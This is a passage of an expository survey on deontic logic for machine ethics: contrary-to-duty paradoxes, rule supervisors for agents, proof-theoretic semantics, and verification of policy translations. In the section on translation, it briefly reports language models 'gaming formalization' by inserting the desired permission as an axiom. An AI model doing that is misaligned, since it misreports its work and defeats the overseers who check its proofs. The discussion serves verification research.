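José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed another semantics for violated duties. Their models specify what is obligatory in each *context*, which is a set of worlds that are still possible. Several conditions govern how duties in different contexts relate. In *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, Kjos-Hanssen (2017) proved that three of these conditions have an absurd consequence. If a surgeon ought to operate and doesn't, then any unrelated action becomes obligatory, such as switching off another patient's life support.

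1. Jones ought to operate.
2. He also ought to operate in the narrower context where either he operates or the life support stays on, because a duty persists in any narrower context where it can still be fulfilled.
3. Therefore, with all worlds back in consideration, it ought to be that either Jones operates or the robot switches off the life support. This step uses a condition that turns a duty in a narrow context into a duty, in a wider one, to fulfill it or be outside the narrow context.
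4. The duty in line 3 persists in the context where Jones doesn't operate, because switching off the life support would still fulfill it.
5. In that context, the only way to fulfill it is to switch off the life support, so the robot ought to do so.

Standard deontic logic also has "or" duties like the one in line 3, but in Carmo and Jones's semantics, the other option becomes a duty of its own once the good option is no longer possible. System E blocks the argument because its duties don't automatically carry over to narrower contexts.

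Kjos-Hanssen had found a related problem in a student paper in 1996. Carmo and Jones responded by weakening a condition about combining duties, but the 2017 proof doesn't use that condition. They revised their system again in 2022, but Kjos-Hanssen (2026) found in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* that a milder problem remained.

The example is an exam with grades from A to D and F. Given an A or a B, the grade ought to be an A, and given a C or a D, it ought to be a C. So in both cases it ought to be "A or C". The conditions extend this duty to the combined context of A, B, C or D, and then preserve it in the narrower context of B, C or D, where an A is no longer possible. The student therefore ought to get a C, even though a B is available and better.

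Kjos-Hanssen also proved that the full set of conditions from 1997 allows only three kinds of finite model. The first has no duties, and the second has only duties that nobody can violate. In the third, a single world is forbidden and the only real duty is to avoid it. Hardly any hospital policy fits such models. Kjos-Hanssen verified these results in Lean.

Errors like this in a semantics can affect work that builds on it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used an extension of Carmo and Jones's logic to verify Gewirth's argument. Their Isabelle proof is still correct, but it shows only that the conclusion follows under that logic's conditions. A faithfulness proof would not have revealed the problem, since a faithful embedding reproduces the semantics, including its mistakes. Designers are more likely to catch such mistakes by adding a violation to the premises and checking whether an absurd duty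 follows, as Benzmüller and colleagues did with Mary.

### Rules that can lose

Defeasible deontic logic changes what counts as a proof. A policy consists of rules and a list of priorities between them. *Strict* rules have no exceptions, *defeasible* rules hold unless something overrides them, and *defeaters* can only block a conclusion. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state the conditions for proving a duty Op from defeasible rules. Slightly simplified, they are:

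- the conditions of at least one rule for Op are met;
- every rule for O¬p either has an unmet condition or loses to a stronger rule for Op whose conditions are met.

Suppose a robot has the rules "if Jones ought to operate, he ought to tell the patient" and "if Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient". Jones ought to operate but doesn't, so both rules apply. If neither rule has priority, each blocks the other, and the robot derives neither Ot (he ought to tell the patient) nor O¬t (he ought not to). If designers give priority to the rule about not operating, the robot derives O¬t. It can still prove that Jones ought to operate, so it can recognize the violation. The robot doesn't derive a contradiction in either case, and the conflict over telling the patient doesn't affect its conclusions about anyone's life support.

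But if an agent may do whatever it can't prove forbidden, an unresolved conflict leaves it free to either tell the patient or stay silent.

Piazza and Sabatini's calculus for norms with exceptions treats conflicts differently. It can derive a duty if the duty follows from at least one way of applying as many norms as possible without inconsistency. It could therefore derive Ot in one derivation and O¬t in another, and an agent that uses it needs some further way to choose between them. Piazza and Sabatini argue that a more cautious approach would discard duties that an agent could have fulfilled.

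### A Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts

Neufeld and colleagues used defeasible deontic logic to supervise a program that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns points by eating ghosts, which are edible for a while after Pac-Man eats a power pellet. A "vegan" policy forbids eating any ghost, and a "vegetarian" policy forbids eating the blue ghost but allows eating the others.

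Before each move, a theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves the norms forbid. The supervisor removes those moves, and the learned strategy picks the best remaining move. Designers can change the norms without retraining the program. The table gives results for a strategy that had learned to hunt ghosts, with 100 games per row.

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
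|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Vegan | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Vegetarian | 94% | 1,413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Vegetarian, avoiding risky places | 87% | 1,336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Some violations happened because the program lacked a fact. If Pac-Man reaches a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same step, the ghost isn't yet edible when the supervisor checks the move, so the prohibition doesn't apply. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that does wrong because it can't recognize the act as wrong. They used logs of the violations to find four risky places in the maze and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near.

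Sometimes Pac-Man has no permissible move, for instance when it is trapped between two edible ghosts. The supervisor then chooses the lesser evil by scoring each move. It supposes that the move is obligatory, then subtracts the number of norms this defeats from the number that apply, and picks the move with the highest score. This keeps the agent moving, but it counts every norm equally, so in a hospital, failing to record a dose would count as much as ending a patient's life support.

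In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) give norms weights, and the agent chooses the decision with the lowest total weight of violations. Norms can depend on what agents believe, so the best decision according to the agent's beliefs may differ from the best one according to the facts. The paper identifies conditions under which the two are the same, and conditions under which an agent can quickly translate its choice into a standard optimization problem.

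An agent can obey norms without becoming worse at its task. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares simulated rescuers, some of which have a duty to stay out of hazardous areas. When crossing a hazard carried a penalty, a rescuer with this duty completed 81.3% of its assigned rescues without a violation. A rescuer that pursued only its assignment completed 72.6%, probably because its shorter routes through hazards took longer. A third rescuer had the same duty but also weighed the benefit of saving other victims. It committed no violations and saved more people but completed relatively few of its assigned rescues.

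### A robot arm with a duty to repair violations

*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that is given laws to follow as it pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The center cell is off limits, but a green sign permits entry, and this permission overrides the prohibition. To get a green sign, the robot must first push the cube to a checkpoint. If the cube has already crossed the center illegally, the sign turns red instead.

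One law requires the robot to keep the cube out of the center and, if it is there anyway, to move it out. The laws also include a deliberate conflict. Under a red sign, one law requires the cube to be in the center and another forbids it. Both options then count as permitted, which triggers a further law requiring the robot to stop moving.

The robot sees the cube through a camera and uses a learned model to predict where each push will move the cube. It discards any push that it predicts will break the law. Waldner and colleagues ran each version of the robot 400 times and counted a run as lawful if no part of the cube entered a forbidden cell.

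The robot with laws was lawful in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the robot without them. It reached its goal in 66.2% of runs, while the robot without laws nearly always did. Waldner and colleagues raised the share of lawful runs to 88.7% by having the robot treat the cube as extending four centimeters further than it did. A version that received the cube's true position from the simulator reached 93%, so most of the unlawful runs came from errors in perception and prediction.

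These errors also triggered the duty to repair violations, so the robot changed its plans to make up for violations it hadn't committed. It derived a duty to move the cube out of the center 129 times. The reasoning was valid each time, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there. Reaching a verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, compared with 12.5 seconds to plan each push.

In another experiment, Waldner and colleagues added, partway through each run, a law that required the cube to return to its starting cell and ended any permission from a green sign. The cube was in the center at that moment in 152 of the 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there legally until then. Under the fallback duty, the cube left the center by the next step in 114 of those 152 runs.

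Even the simple ban on the center cell needs interpretation before a planner can apply it. Waldner and colleagues rescored the same runs under different readings of the ban. The robot obeyed it in 65.5% of runs if no part of the cube may ever touch the center cell, and in 97.8% if the cube's midpoint just can't be in that cell when the cube is at rest.

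## Can rules of inference alone give "ought" its meaning?

Bringsjord and colleagues gave their hospital robots a proof calculus and left the semantics to logicians. This engineering decision is compatible with the view that "ought" gets its meaning from Horty's models, which logicians can use to show that the calculus is sound. Bringsjord's group later adopted a much stronger, philosophical claim, that the rules of inference are all the meaning "ought" has. If so, there are no independent truth conditions to check the rules against, and designers need another way to recognize a bad rule.

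### Meaning from rules

*Proof-theoretic semantics* makes the stronger claim that rules of inference themselves give logical expressions their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics* traces this view to remarks that the logician Gerhard Gentzen made in the 1930s about natural deduction. In that style of calculus, an expression such as "and" has two kinds of rule. An *introduction rule* lets us infer "p and q" from the two premises p and q. *Elimination rules* let us infer p from "p and q", and likewise q. Gentzen thought that the introduction rules more or less define the expression and that the elimination rules follow from that definition.

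Gheorghiu, Gu and Pym (2024), in *A Note on the Practice of Logical Inferentialism*, apply the idea to the ordinary word "vixen". To know what "Luna is a vixen" means is to know that we can infer it from "Luna is a fox" and "Luna is female" together, and that we can infer each of those from it.

In 1965, Dag Prawitz made Gentzen's remark more precise. If a proof introduces an expression and immediately eliminates it, we must be able to remove the detour. Someone who infers "p and q" from p and q, and then infers p, already had a proof of p. Michael Dummett called this fit between introduction and elimination rules *harmony*. He also connected the approach to rejecting the idea that every sentence is true or false whether or not we could ever recognize which. *Towards an Inferentialist Account of Information Through Proof-theoretic Semantics* (2026) tries to explain information through inference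 instead of truth.

Norms seem to suit this treatment because it is doubtful that they are true or false. The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the resulting puzzle, known as *Jørgensen's dilemma*, in the 1930s. "Keep your promises! This is one of your promises. So keep it!" looks like good reasoning. But if a valid inference is one that preserves truth, commands can't take part in one, because a command can't be true.

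One response is that deontic logic deals only with statements *about* norms, such as "the hospital's policy requires robots to record doses", which are true or false. That covers a robot reasoning about its policy, but not the committee deriving one command from another. In their 1990 article "Logic Without Truth", Carlos Alchourrón and Antonio Martino instead gave up the assumption that logic needs truth. They took the consequence relation as basic and used rules to determine how expressions behave in it.

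A single rule of this kind supports many inferences about duties. If q follows from some premises, then a duty to ensure q follows from duties to ensure each premise. Since q follows from p → q and p, Oq follows from O(p → q) and Op. We can therefore derive the medication robot's duty to record the dose without mentioning acceptable worlds.

### Deleting the semantics

Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute builds logics that it calls *cognitive calculi*. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* starts from an ordinary logic, which has a formal language, a set of inference schemata (patterns for rules of inference) and a formal semantics S, and changes it in three steps:

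1. Add operators for mental states, such as knowing and believing, and expressions about what is provable.
2. "Delete S", and move anything worth keeping from it into the inference schemata.
3. Add schemata for the new operators.

The best-known result is the deontic cognitive event calculus. It combines a first-order theory of events and their effects with operators for perception, knowledge, belief, communication, desire, intention and obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, list its schemata. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that agent a has an obligation at time t, in situation φ, to see to χ, where χ concerns an action. One schema governs this operator. It lets a reasoner infer that a *intends* χ from three premises:

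- a believes that it is in situation φ;
- a believes that it has the obligation O(a, t, φ, χ);
- a really does have that obligation.

This is an elimination rule, which determines what follows from an obligation. No schema in the list determines when an obligation exists, so the calculus lacks an introduction rule, the kind of rule Gentzen regarded as defining a symbol. Some proof-theoretic semanticists treat elimination rules as basic, so the calculus may still be able to give "ought" its meaning.

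The rule's content is more troubling. Suppose the surgeon Jones knows that he ought to operate but doesn't intend to. The schema implies that he does intend to, which contradicts the facts, and in classical logic anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that a robot may do anything. Other versions of the calculus have modelled *akrasia*, or weakness of will, but in this one nobody can recognize a duty and decide to ignore it.

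The operators also need more than ordinary first-order logic. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a prover could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive a contradiction. Bringsjord's group avoided this for the hospital robots by encoding the whole calculus in first-order logic, but Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider that method extremely slow. Their program ShadowProver instead replaces each formula about a mental state with a single letter before it calls a first-order prover, so the prover can't substitute anything inside the formula. It alternates between calling the prover and applying the other schemata.

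### A semantics made of proofs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019), in *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, accept possible worlds as an account of necessity and possibility but not of mental states. They object that modeling mental states this way is not cognitively realistic, and that possible worlds cannot easily represent the justification that knowledge requires.

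A common objection to possible-worlds semantics is that it is unrealistic, because an agent that knows whatever is true in all the worlds its knowledge leaves open knows every logical truth. The cognitive calculus has a similar problem, since its schemata let an agent know anything it could prove from what it knows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that this idealizes human reasoners.

Their broadest argument is about truth conditions in general. To work out whether "if p, then q" is true, we apply a clause that itself contains an "if": the sentence is true if and only if, if p is true, then q is true. Nobody could use this clause without already knowing how to reason with "if", so they conclude that inference comes first. This is a good reason to think that truth conditions can't replace the ability to infer. But truth conditions can still be useful even though using them requires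 inference. Using a countermodel requires inference too, and countermodels still expose bad rules.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord then give a semantics for a small fragment of their logic that contains "not", "or" and "agent a believes that". A *structure* consists of a set of propositional formulas and, for each agent, another structure that represents the agent's beliefs. A propositional formula is true in a structure if the structure's formulas *prove* it. "The nurse believes that the patient has had a dose" is true if "the patient has had a dose" is true in the nurse's structure. They argue that resolution, the rule that combines "or" statements, preserves this kind of truth, both in general and inside an agent's beliefs.

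The clauses need some repair. Suppose a set contains only "the doctor or the nurse gave the dose". The set proves this sentence, so it is true. But a separate clause makes an "or" sentence true only if one of its parts is true, and the set proves neither part. The clause for "or" should therefore apply only to formulas about beliefs. Gheorghiu and colleagues report that in intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false, a similar clause produces a semantics for which the standard calculus is incomplete.

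Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define "a ought to see to ψ in situation φ" as "if a believes φ, then a knows that it intends ψ", which they call a solution "sort of". If this "if" is the ordinary one of propositional logic, the definition fails in two ways. First, a robot that doesn't believe its patient is in pain has a duty to do anything whatsoever in the event of pain, because an "if" sentence with a false condition is true. Second, a robot that believes its patient is in pain but doesn't intend to bring medication has no duty to bring any, so it could never be guilty of neglect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left soundness and completeness theorems for more of the operators to future work.

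### Double effect by proof

Without a finished semantics, the calculus can still do practical work. The HERA robots tested the principle of double effect by altering a causal model. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated it with proofs, using these conditions:

| Condition on the action | What the program checks |
|---|---|
| It is not forbidden | The premises don't prove a prohibition |
| The good outweighs the bad | The premises prove that the net value exceeds a threshold |
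| The agent intends a good effect | The premises prove such an intention |
| The agent intends no bad effect | The premises don't prove such an intention |
| The harm is not a means to the good | The premises prove that it is not a means |
| The agent would rather not have to act | Nothing; the condition was too hard to automate |

The last condition concerns what the agent would prefer if things were different. Later in 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* presented an implemented system for reasoning with such conditionals.

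To find out whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes every premise that mentions the things involved in the first effect. If the second effect then doesn't occur, the first was a means to it. For example, without the premises about a stone, the window it hit doesn't break. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the test is less convincing when both effects involve the same object. If a bat hits a window, the test deletes the premises about the window as well as those about the bat.

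Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried the program on two trolley problems. In both, a trolley is heading toward two people. The agent can save them in one problem by switching the trolley to a track where a third person stands, and in the other by pushing a third person in front of it. Either action kills the third person. Each death has a value of −1 and the threshold is 0.5. The premises include an obligation to save the two people, and the agent's intention to save them follows from it by the obligation schema. They would have preferred the agent to derive this obligation from more basic premises.

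The program permitted switching and rejected pushing. If we delete the premises about the third person, the switched trolley still misses the two people, but in the pushing case nothing stops it. The scenarios needed 39 and 38 formulas. Simulating the events took 1.116 seconds for switching, 0.801 seconds for pushing, and about 0.6 seconds for each scenario if the agent did nothing. The checks on prohibition and intention took 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together. Showing that the harm was not a means took 0.49 seconds for switching, and showing that this condition failed took 0.055 seconds for pushing.

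These results don't satisfy the proof requirement, because two of the conditions depend on the absence of a proof. "Not forbidden" here means permitted by default, so a robot whose database lacks the relevant prohibition would pass.

Two of the published formulas also don't match their English explanations. The one for "not forbidden" has an extra negation, so read literally, it excludes actions that the premises prove permissible. The one for "means" reverses which premises to keep and which to delete. Readers can spot these errors because the English explanations show what Govindarajulu and Bringsjord intended. If the formulas alone determined the meaning, readers would have no independent standard for correcting them.

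The method also requires access to an agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends the dog's death, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Nobody could verify compliance in a system that reveals only its inputs and outputs, and asking it about its intentions would mean relying on its honesty.

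### Tonk

The philosopher Arthur Prior published the classic objection to meaning from rules in 1960. He invented a connective, "tonk", with two rules:

- from p, infer "p tonk q";
- from "p tonk q", infer q.

Suppose a robot knows that it is Tuesday. The rules for the connective "tonk" let it infer "it is Tuesday tonk I may switch off the life support", and from that, "I may switch off the life support". Under these rules, any sentence can be derived from any other, so a set of rules doesn't necessarily give an expression a usable meaning.

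The definition of a cognitive calculus doesn't exclude such rules. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2020) allow the premises and conclusion of a schema to be any formal statements about formulas. They accept, for example, a schema that infers "a is big" from "the set a has as many members as there are natural numbers". Designers therefore have to supply their own test for good rules.

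Harmony is one such test, and tonk fails it because it combines the introduction rule of "or" with the elimination rule of "and", which don't fit together. If a proof goes from p to "p tonk q" to q, we can't remove the detour, because a proof of p needn't contain a proof of q.

Nuel Belnap proposed another test, *conservativeness*, in 1962. A new expression passes if adding it creates no new inferences between sentences that don't contain it. Tonk fails, since it lets us infer "it is raining" from "it is Tuesday". The operator O of standard deontic logic passes, because it adds no inferences between sentences that don't mention duty.

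### Mally's axioms

A logic of duty can pass Belnap's test and still be useless, as Mally's system of 1926 shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic* sets out his five axioms. In modern notation, with U for "the unconditionally obligatory", they are:

1. ((p → Oq) ∧ (q → r)) → (p → Or)
2. ((p → Oq) ∧ (p → Or)) → (p → O(q ∧ r))
3. (p → Oq) ↔ O(p → q)
4. OU
5. ¬(U → O¬U)

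Axiom 1 looks harmless. If p makes q a duty, and q implies r, then p makes r a duty. But the arrow in q → r is the ordinary "if" of propositional logic, which is true whenever r is true. That is enough to derive p → Op:

1. p, a supposition
2. U → p, from 1
3. OU, by axiom 4
4. Op, from 2 and 3 by axiom 1

The converse, Op → p, takes a few more lines:

1. Op and ¬p, a supposition
2. U → Op, because Op is true
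3. p → ¬U, because p is false
4. U → O¬U, from 2 and 3 by axiom 1
5. This contradicts axiom 5, so if Op is true, p is true as well.

Mally noticed that his axioms had strange consequences, for example that U is equivalent to any logical truth. He called them surprising but defended them as part of a theory of "correct willing". His book doesn't contain the formula Op ↔ p, which Karl Menger derived in 1939. Menger pointed out that one could therefore insert or delete the symbol for "ought" anywhere in a formula without changing anything.

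Unlike the rules for tonk, Mally's axioms are consistent, because all five become tautologies if we delete every O and replace U with a logical truth. For the same reason, the system is conservative, meaning that any theorem without O or U was already provable in propositional logic.

Harmony doesn't rule out the collapse either. Suppose an operator has the introduction rule "from p, infer Op" and the elimination rule "from Op, infer p". These rules are in perfect harmony, and any detour through them is easy to remove, but the operator they define just means "it is the case that". So harmony can show that rules define an operator, but not that the operator expresses duty.

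Menger blamed the collapse partly on classical logic, and many proof-theoretic semanticists prefer intuitionistic logic anyway. In intuitionistic logic, Mally's axioms still prove that whatever happens ought to happen, though they no longer prove the converse. A better repair is to drop axiom 3 and restrict axiom 1 to cases where q → r is *provable*, not just true. Apart from the symbol U, the result is standard deontic logic.

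### Showing that something has no proof

We reject Mally's system because people often fail to do what they ought to do, so nobody who understands "ought" would infer Op from p. Someone who thinks that rules give "ought" its meaning can agree, since the way we use a word includes the inferences we refuse to make. But they need a way to show that a calculus does not allow an inference, preferably without countermodels, and Gentzen's sequent calculus provides one.

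A sequent p, q ⇒ r means that r follows from p and q. If nothing stands on the right, the formulas on the left contradict each other. Besides the usual rules for "not", "and", "or" and "if", two rules suffice for standard deontic logic:

- If p₁, …, pₙ ⇒ q, then Op₁, …, Opₙ ⇒ Oq.
- If p₁, …, pₙ ⇒ (nothing), then Op₁, …, Opₙ ⇒ (nothing).

The first rule gave the medication robot its duty to record the dose. When there are no premises on the left, it is the rule of necessitation. The second rule prevents conflicting obligations by making Op and O¬p contradict each other, because p and ¬p do.

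People usually prove things through intermediate results. The *cut* rule allows this. If some premises prove r, and r together with other premises proves q, then all those premises together prove q. A search for proofs with cut is hard to control, because r could be any formula. *Cut elimination* is the theorem that every proof with cuts can be turned into one without them. Gentzen proved it for first-order logic, and it also holds with the two rules for O. In a proof without cuts, every formula is part of some formula in the sequent being proved, so we can check every way the proof could have ended.

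There is no proof of p ⇒ Op. Only the first rule produces a formula beginning with O on the right, and it requires every formula on the left to begin with O too. We could drop p as an unused premise, but then we would have to prove p from nothing, which is impossible. There is no proof of Op ⇒ p either. Neither rule leaves a plain p on the right, so we would have to prove p from nothing or show that p contradicts itself, and both are impossible. We can therefore show that neither half of Mally's collapse is provable without referring to possible worlds.

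Tonk fails this test too. We can prove p ⇒ p tonk q and p tonk q ⇒ q, and a cut then gives p ⇒ q, which has no proof without cuts. The harmonious operator that means "it is the case that" passes, so passing doesn't show that a set of rules is right for duty. Cut elimination does let us find out exactly which inferences a set of rules allows, and people can then compare these with the ones they accept.

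### Rules from the Mīmāṃsā school

The Mīmāṃsā school of Indian philosophy spent many centuries interpreting the commands in the Vedas, the sacred texts of Hinduism, and stated general principles for doing so. In 2015, Agata Ciabattoni, Elisa Freschi, Francesco Genco and Björn Lellmann turned some of these principles into a deontic logic. Roughly, they are:

- If doing one thing requires doing another, a duty to do the first under some conditions is also a duty to do the second under those conditions.
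- Two acts that exclude each other can't both be duties under the same conditions.
- If two descriptions of the conditions always apply together, the same duties hold under both.

The four researchers converted the principles from the texts into a sequent calculus with cut elimination, and used it to show that the logic is decidable. They added a semantics afterwards, in which a model directly lists which states of affairs are obligatory under which conditions.

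The models were used to study an old puzzle. The Vedas forbid harming any living being, but they also prescribe a harmful ritual, the Śyena, for anyone who wishes to kill an enemy. By the first principle, people with this wish have a duty to do something that everyone has a duty not to do. Under the second principle, this isn't a contradiction, because the prohibition is unconditional and the other duty depends on the wish. A model in which all the commands hold confirms that they are consistent.

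In this project, the rules must be faithful to the Mīmāṃsā texts, which are outside the calculus. A scholar of Sanskrit could show that a rule misrepresents a principle, even if the rule has every desirable formal property.

### Soundness without independent truth conditions

A calculus is sound if everything it proves is entailed. If "entailed" just means "provable", every calculus is sound, including one with tonk, so soundness is informative only relative to a standard that the calculus could fail to meet.

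Prawitz developed a standard of validity that doesn't rely on truth. A proof that doesn't depend on assumptions is valid if we can reduce it to a proof that ends with an introduction rule and has valid parts. Introduction rules can't fail this test because they count as definitions, but elimination rules can, as the one for tonk does. An introduction rule for "ought" would have to state when someone has a duty, which is what an ethical policy is for. Prawitz's test could therefore show that a robot draws the right conclusions from its policy's definition of duty, but not that the definition is a good one.

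The semantics that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built from sets of formulas is another possible standard. It is independent enough of the rules that a soundness proof would be worth having, but so far it covers only belief, not duty.

Overseers could also use their own practice as the standard. If they accept a robot's premises and each of its rules, then a proof that it may give an injection commits them to accepting that permission, whether or not norms are ever true. This gives them a reason to trust the proof, but they also have reason to check what the rules imply, since Mally accepted all five of his axioms and they still had unacceptable consequences. Many of the premises, such as "the patient is not allergic to this drug", are not norms and still have to be true.

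Overseers can accept proof-theoretic semantics and still use models as tools. If a calculus is sound for a class of models, a countermodel from that class shows that a formula has no proof, even if the worlds in the countermodel have nothing to do with what "ought" means. So an engineer who accepts Bringsjord's later philosophy can still run a model finder on the hospital's policy.

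## What must be trusted before a proof of permissibility means anything?

Suppose a hospital robot proves that it may give a patient an injection, and a program confirms that every line of the proof follows the rules. The injection may still harm the patient or break the hospital's policy if there is a mistake in any of the following:

1. the translation of the English policy into formulas;
2. the rules of inference, or the truth conditions behind them;
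3. the program that checked the proof;
4. the facts in the robot's database;
5. the machinery that turns the approved formula into a movement of the needle.

The choice of encoding affects how easily people can find mistakes in the translation, the rules and the checker. It matters less for the facts and the machinery.

### The translation

An airline's refund policy begins by saying that passengers who don't travel get no refund if their flight operated. Later it lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let on board. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues had language models translate this policy into formulas. The models turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions, so the formulas implied that a passenger refused boarding both was and wasn't entitled to a refund.

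ARc is an Amazon service that checks chatbots' answers against a policy. It uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true and reports when there are none. The solver found that these formulas could not all be true if a passenger was refused boarding. ARc labelled the case "Impossible" and returned the two conflicting rules. A theorem prover that skipped this test could have used the contradiction to prove any conclusion, including the refund.

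*FaithformBench* (2026), which tests models that translate mathematics, describes a less obvious error. One model received a false statement about a number x for which 3ˣ = 5, and it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the false statement became provable. Likewise, any rule about patients who meet an impossible condition is true because no such patients exist.

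Semantic tools are good at exposing such errors because they produce cases. Someone using a model finder to look for an example of x would find none. People also judge a particular case more easily than a page of formulas. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to access rules for cloud systems. Accuracy on the hardest sub-task rose from 39% to 93% with a tool that worked out which requests a policy allows and described them readably.

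An overseer can more easily spot an invented premise when the proof is readable. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) classifies translation errors, including adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. If a model adds "the robot may give the injection" to the policy, the proof of that permission has one line, and an overseer can see that the hospital never wrote that line.

No tool can prove that a formula means the same thing as the English sentence it translates. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that the two should agree on every decision, but that nobody can check this directly because English is ambiguous. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a formula if it is equivalent to a reading that a linguistic analysis derives from the sentence, so trusting the certificate requires trusting that the analysis derives only acceptable readings.

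### How accurately language models translate policies

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Each model translated a rule into logic, translated the result back into English, and then translated that English into logic again. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. The formulas matched for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. With Claude locating the errors, up to three rounds of repair raised this to between 85.3% and 94.7%.

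These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the solver's check. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 captured the rule, as did 8 of the 11 that had failed. This suggests that the first translation was often fine and the meaning was lost later. The other four formulas each had one detail wrong.

The method also can't detect an omission in the first formula that carries over into the second. Suppose a policy permits a drug for patients who are in pain and have no allergy to it, and the first formula leaves out the allergy condition. The English made from that formula won't mention allergies, and neither will the second formula, so the two formulas will agree and the rule will pass.

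In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate clauses from confidentiality agreements, and claims about those clauses, for a solver. The solver then determined whether each claim followed from its clause, contradicted it, or did neither. Its results matched human labels for 42.1% of the examples with the weakest model and 74.5% with the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always choosing the most common label would have matched 48%.

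Part of the difficulty is in the contracts. One clause allows the use of information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". This seems to forbid using the information for purposes not stated in the agreement, but that assumes the agreement states why the information was disclosed. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

Designers can reduce false permissions by accepting more missed ones. ARc has three models translate each answer, and by default it approves the answer only if all three translations agree. In 1,689 decisions, it approved 10 wrong answers, which An and colleagues describe as 99.4% soundness. This measure differs from soundness in logic, and a system that approved nothing would score 100%. ARc approved 14.9% of the correct answers. With a single translation, it approved 28.0% of them, but it also approved 27 wrong answers.

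After reviewers spent several hours correcting the airline policy, ARc approved none of the wrong answers in a set of 62, down from two, and 45.5% of the correct answers, up from 25.0%. The reviewers had held out only about a third of these test cases while making the corrections.

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar, a language for access rules. Other researchers had already programmed 23 of the 88 rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed 300 runs in which agents had broken none of those 23, and the Cedar rules blocked 55.7% of the runs. They take this as evidence that the translation covers more of the policy than the hand-written rules do.

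Agents tried to change a record in 86 of the 300 runs, and the Cedar rules blocked 85 of these, although the tasks were ordinary and not attacks. This block rate doesn't measure how accurately the rules translate the English policy, since a mistranslated rule that forbade everything would block every run. Somebody would have to compare the blocked runs with the English policy to find out how many broke it.

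For the Lean checker for language-model agents, Sankar and colleagues had a language model translate the English policy for the customer-service tasks into draft rules, then reviewed and corrected them by hand. The final version has 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Two of these rules are stricter than the English policy, and they account for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the checker stopped. The Lean proofs do not show this difference because they concern only the formal policy.

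People make translation errors too. According to *ReForm* (2025), 16.4% of the human-written formal statements in one well-known collection of mathematics problems contain errors of meaning, as do 38.5% in another. A hospital can at least make missing rules easier to spot. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a procedure that numbers every requirement in the English policy and links it to the formal rules that express it.

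### The rules of inference

Suppose a programmer adds a plausible rule to the robot's calculus: from Pp and Pq, infer P(p ∧ q). The policy permits each of two painkillers, so the robot proves that it may give both. If the policy also forbids the combination, the robot can derive a contradiction and, from it, prove any action permissible.

With a calculus, the robot applies the bad rule like any other, and every proof passes the checker. People would find the mistake only if they tried to prove the rule sound or noticed an absurd result. With a semantic embedding, the programmer would have to derive the rule from the truth conditions and would fail. Nitpick could also refute the rule with two acceptable worlds, one for each painkiller.

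The embedding is therefore better at exposing bad rules, but it offers no such protection against bad truth conditions, such as Carmo and Jones's.

### The proof checker

Finding a proof may take a huge program full of shortcuts, or a language model that guesses. The robot's overseers don't have to trust either, because a separate checker verifies every line of the finished proof. Since the checker rejects faulty proofs, a bug in the search program may make the robot miss a permission but won't give it a false one.

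A checker can be short because it never has to decide what to try next. For standard deontic logic, it only has to recognize premises and axioms and confirm that each remaining line follows by modus ponens or necessitation. A bug in the checker is dangerous, however. Let k be "the robot switches off the life support", and consider this "proof":

1. Pk → Pk, a tautology
2. Pk, by modus ponens from 1 and 2

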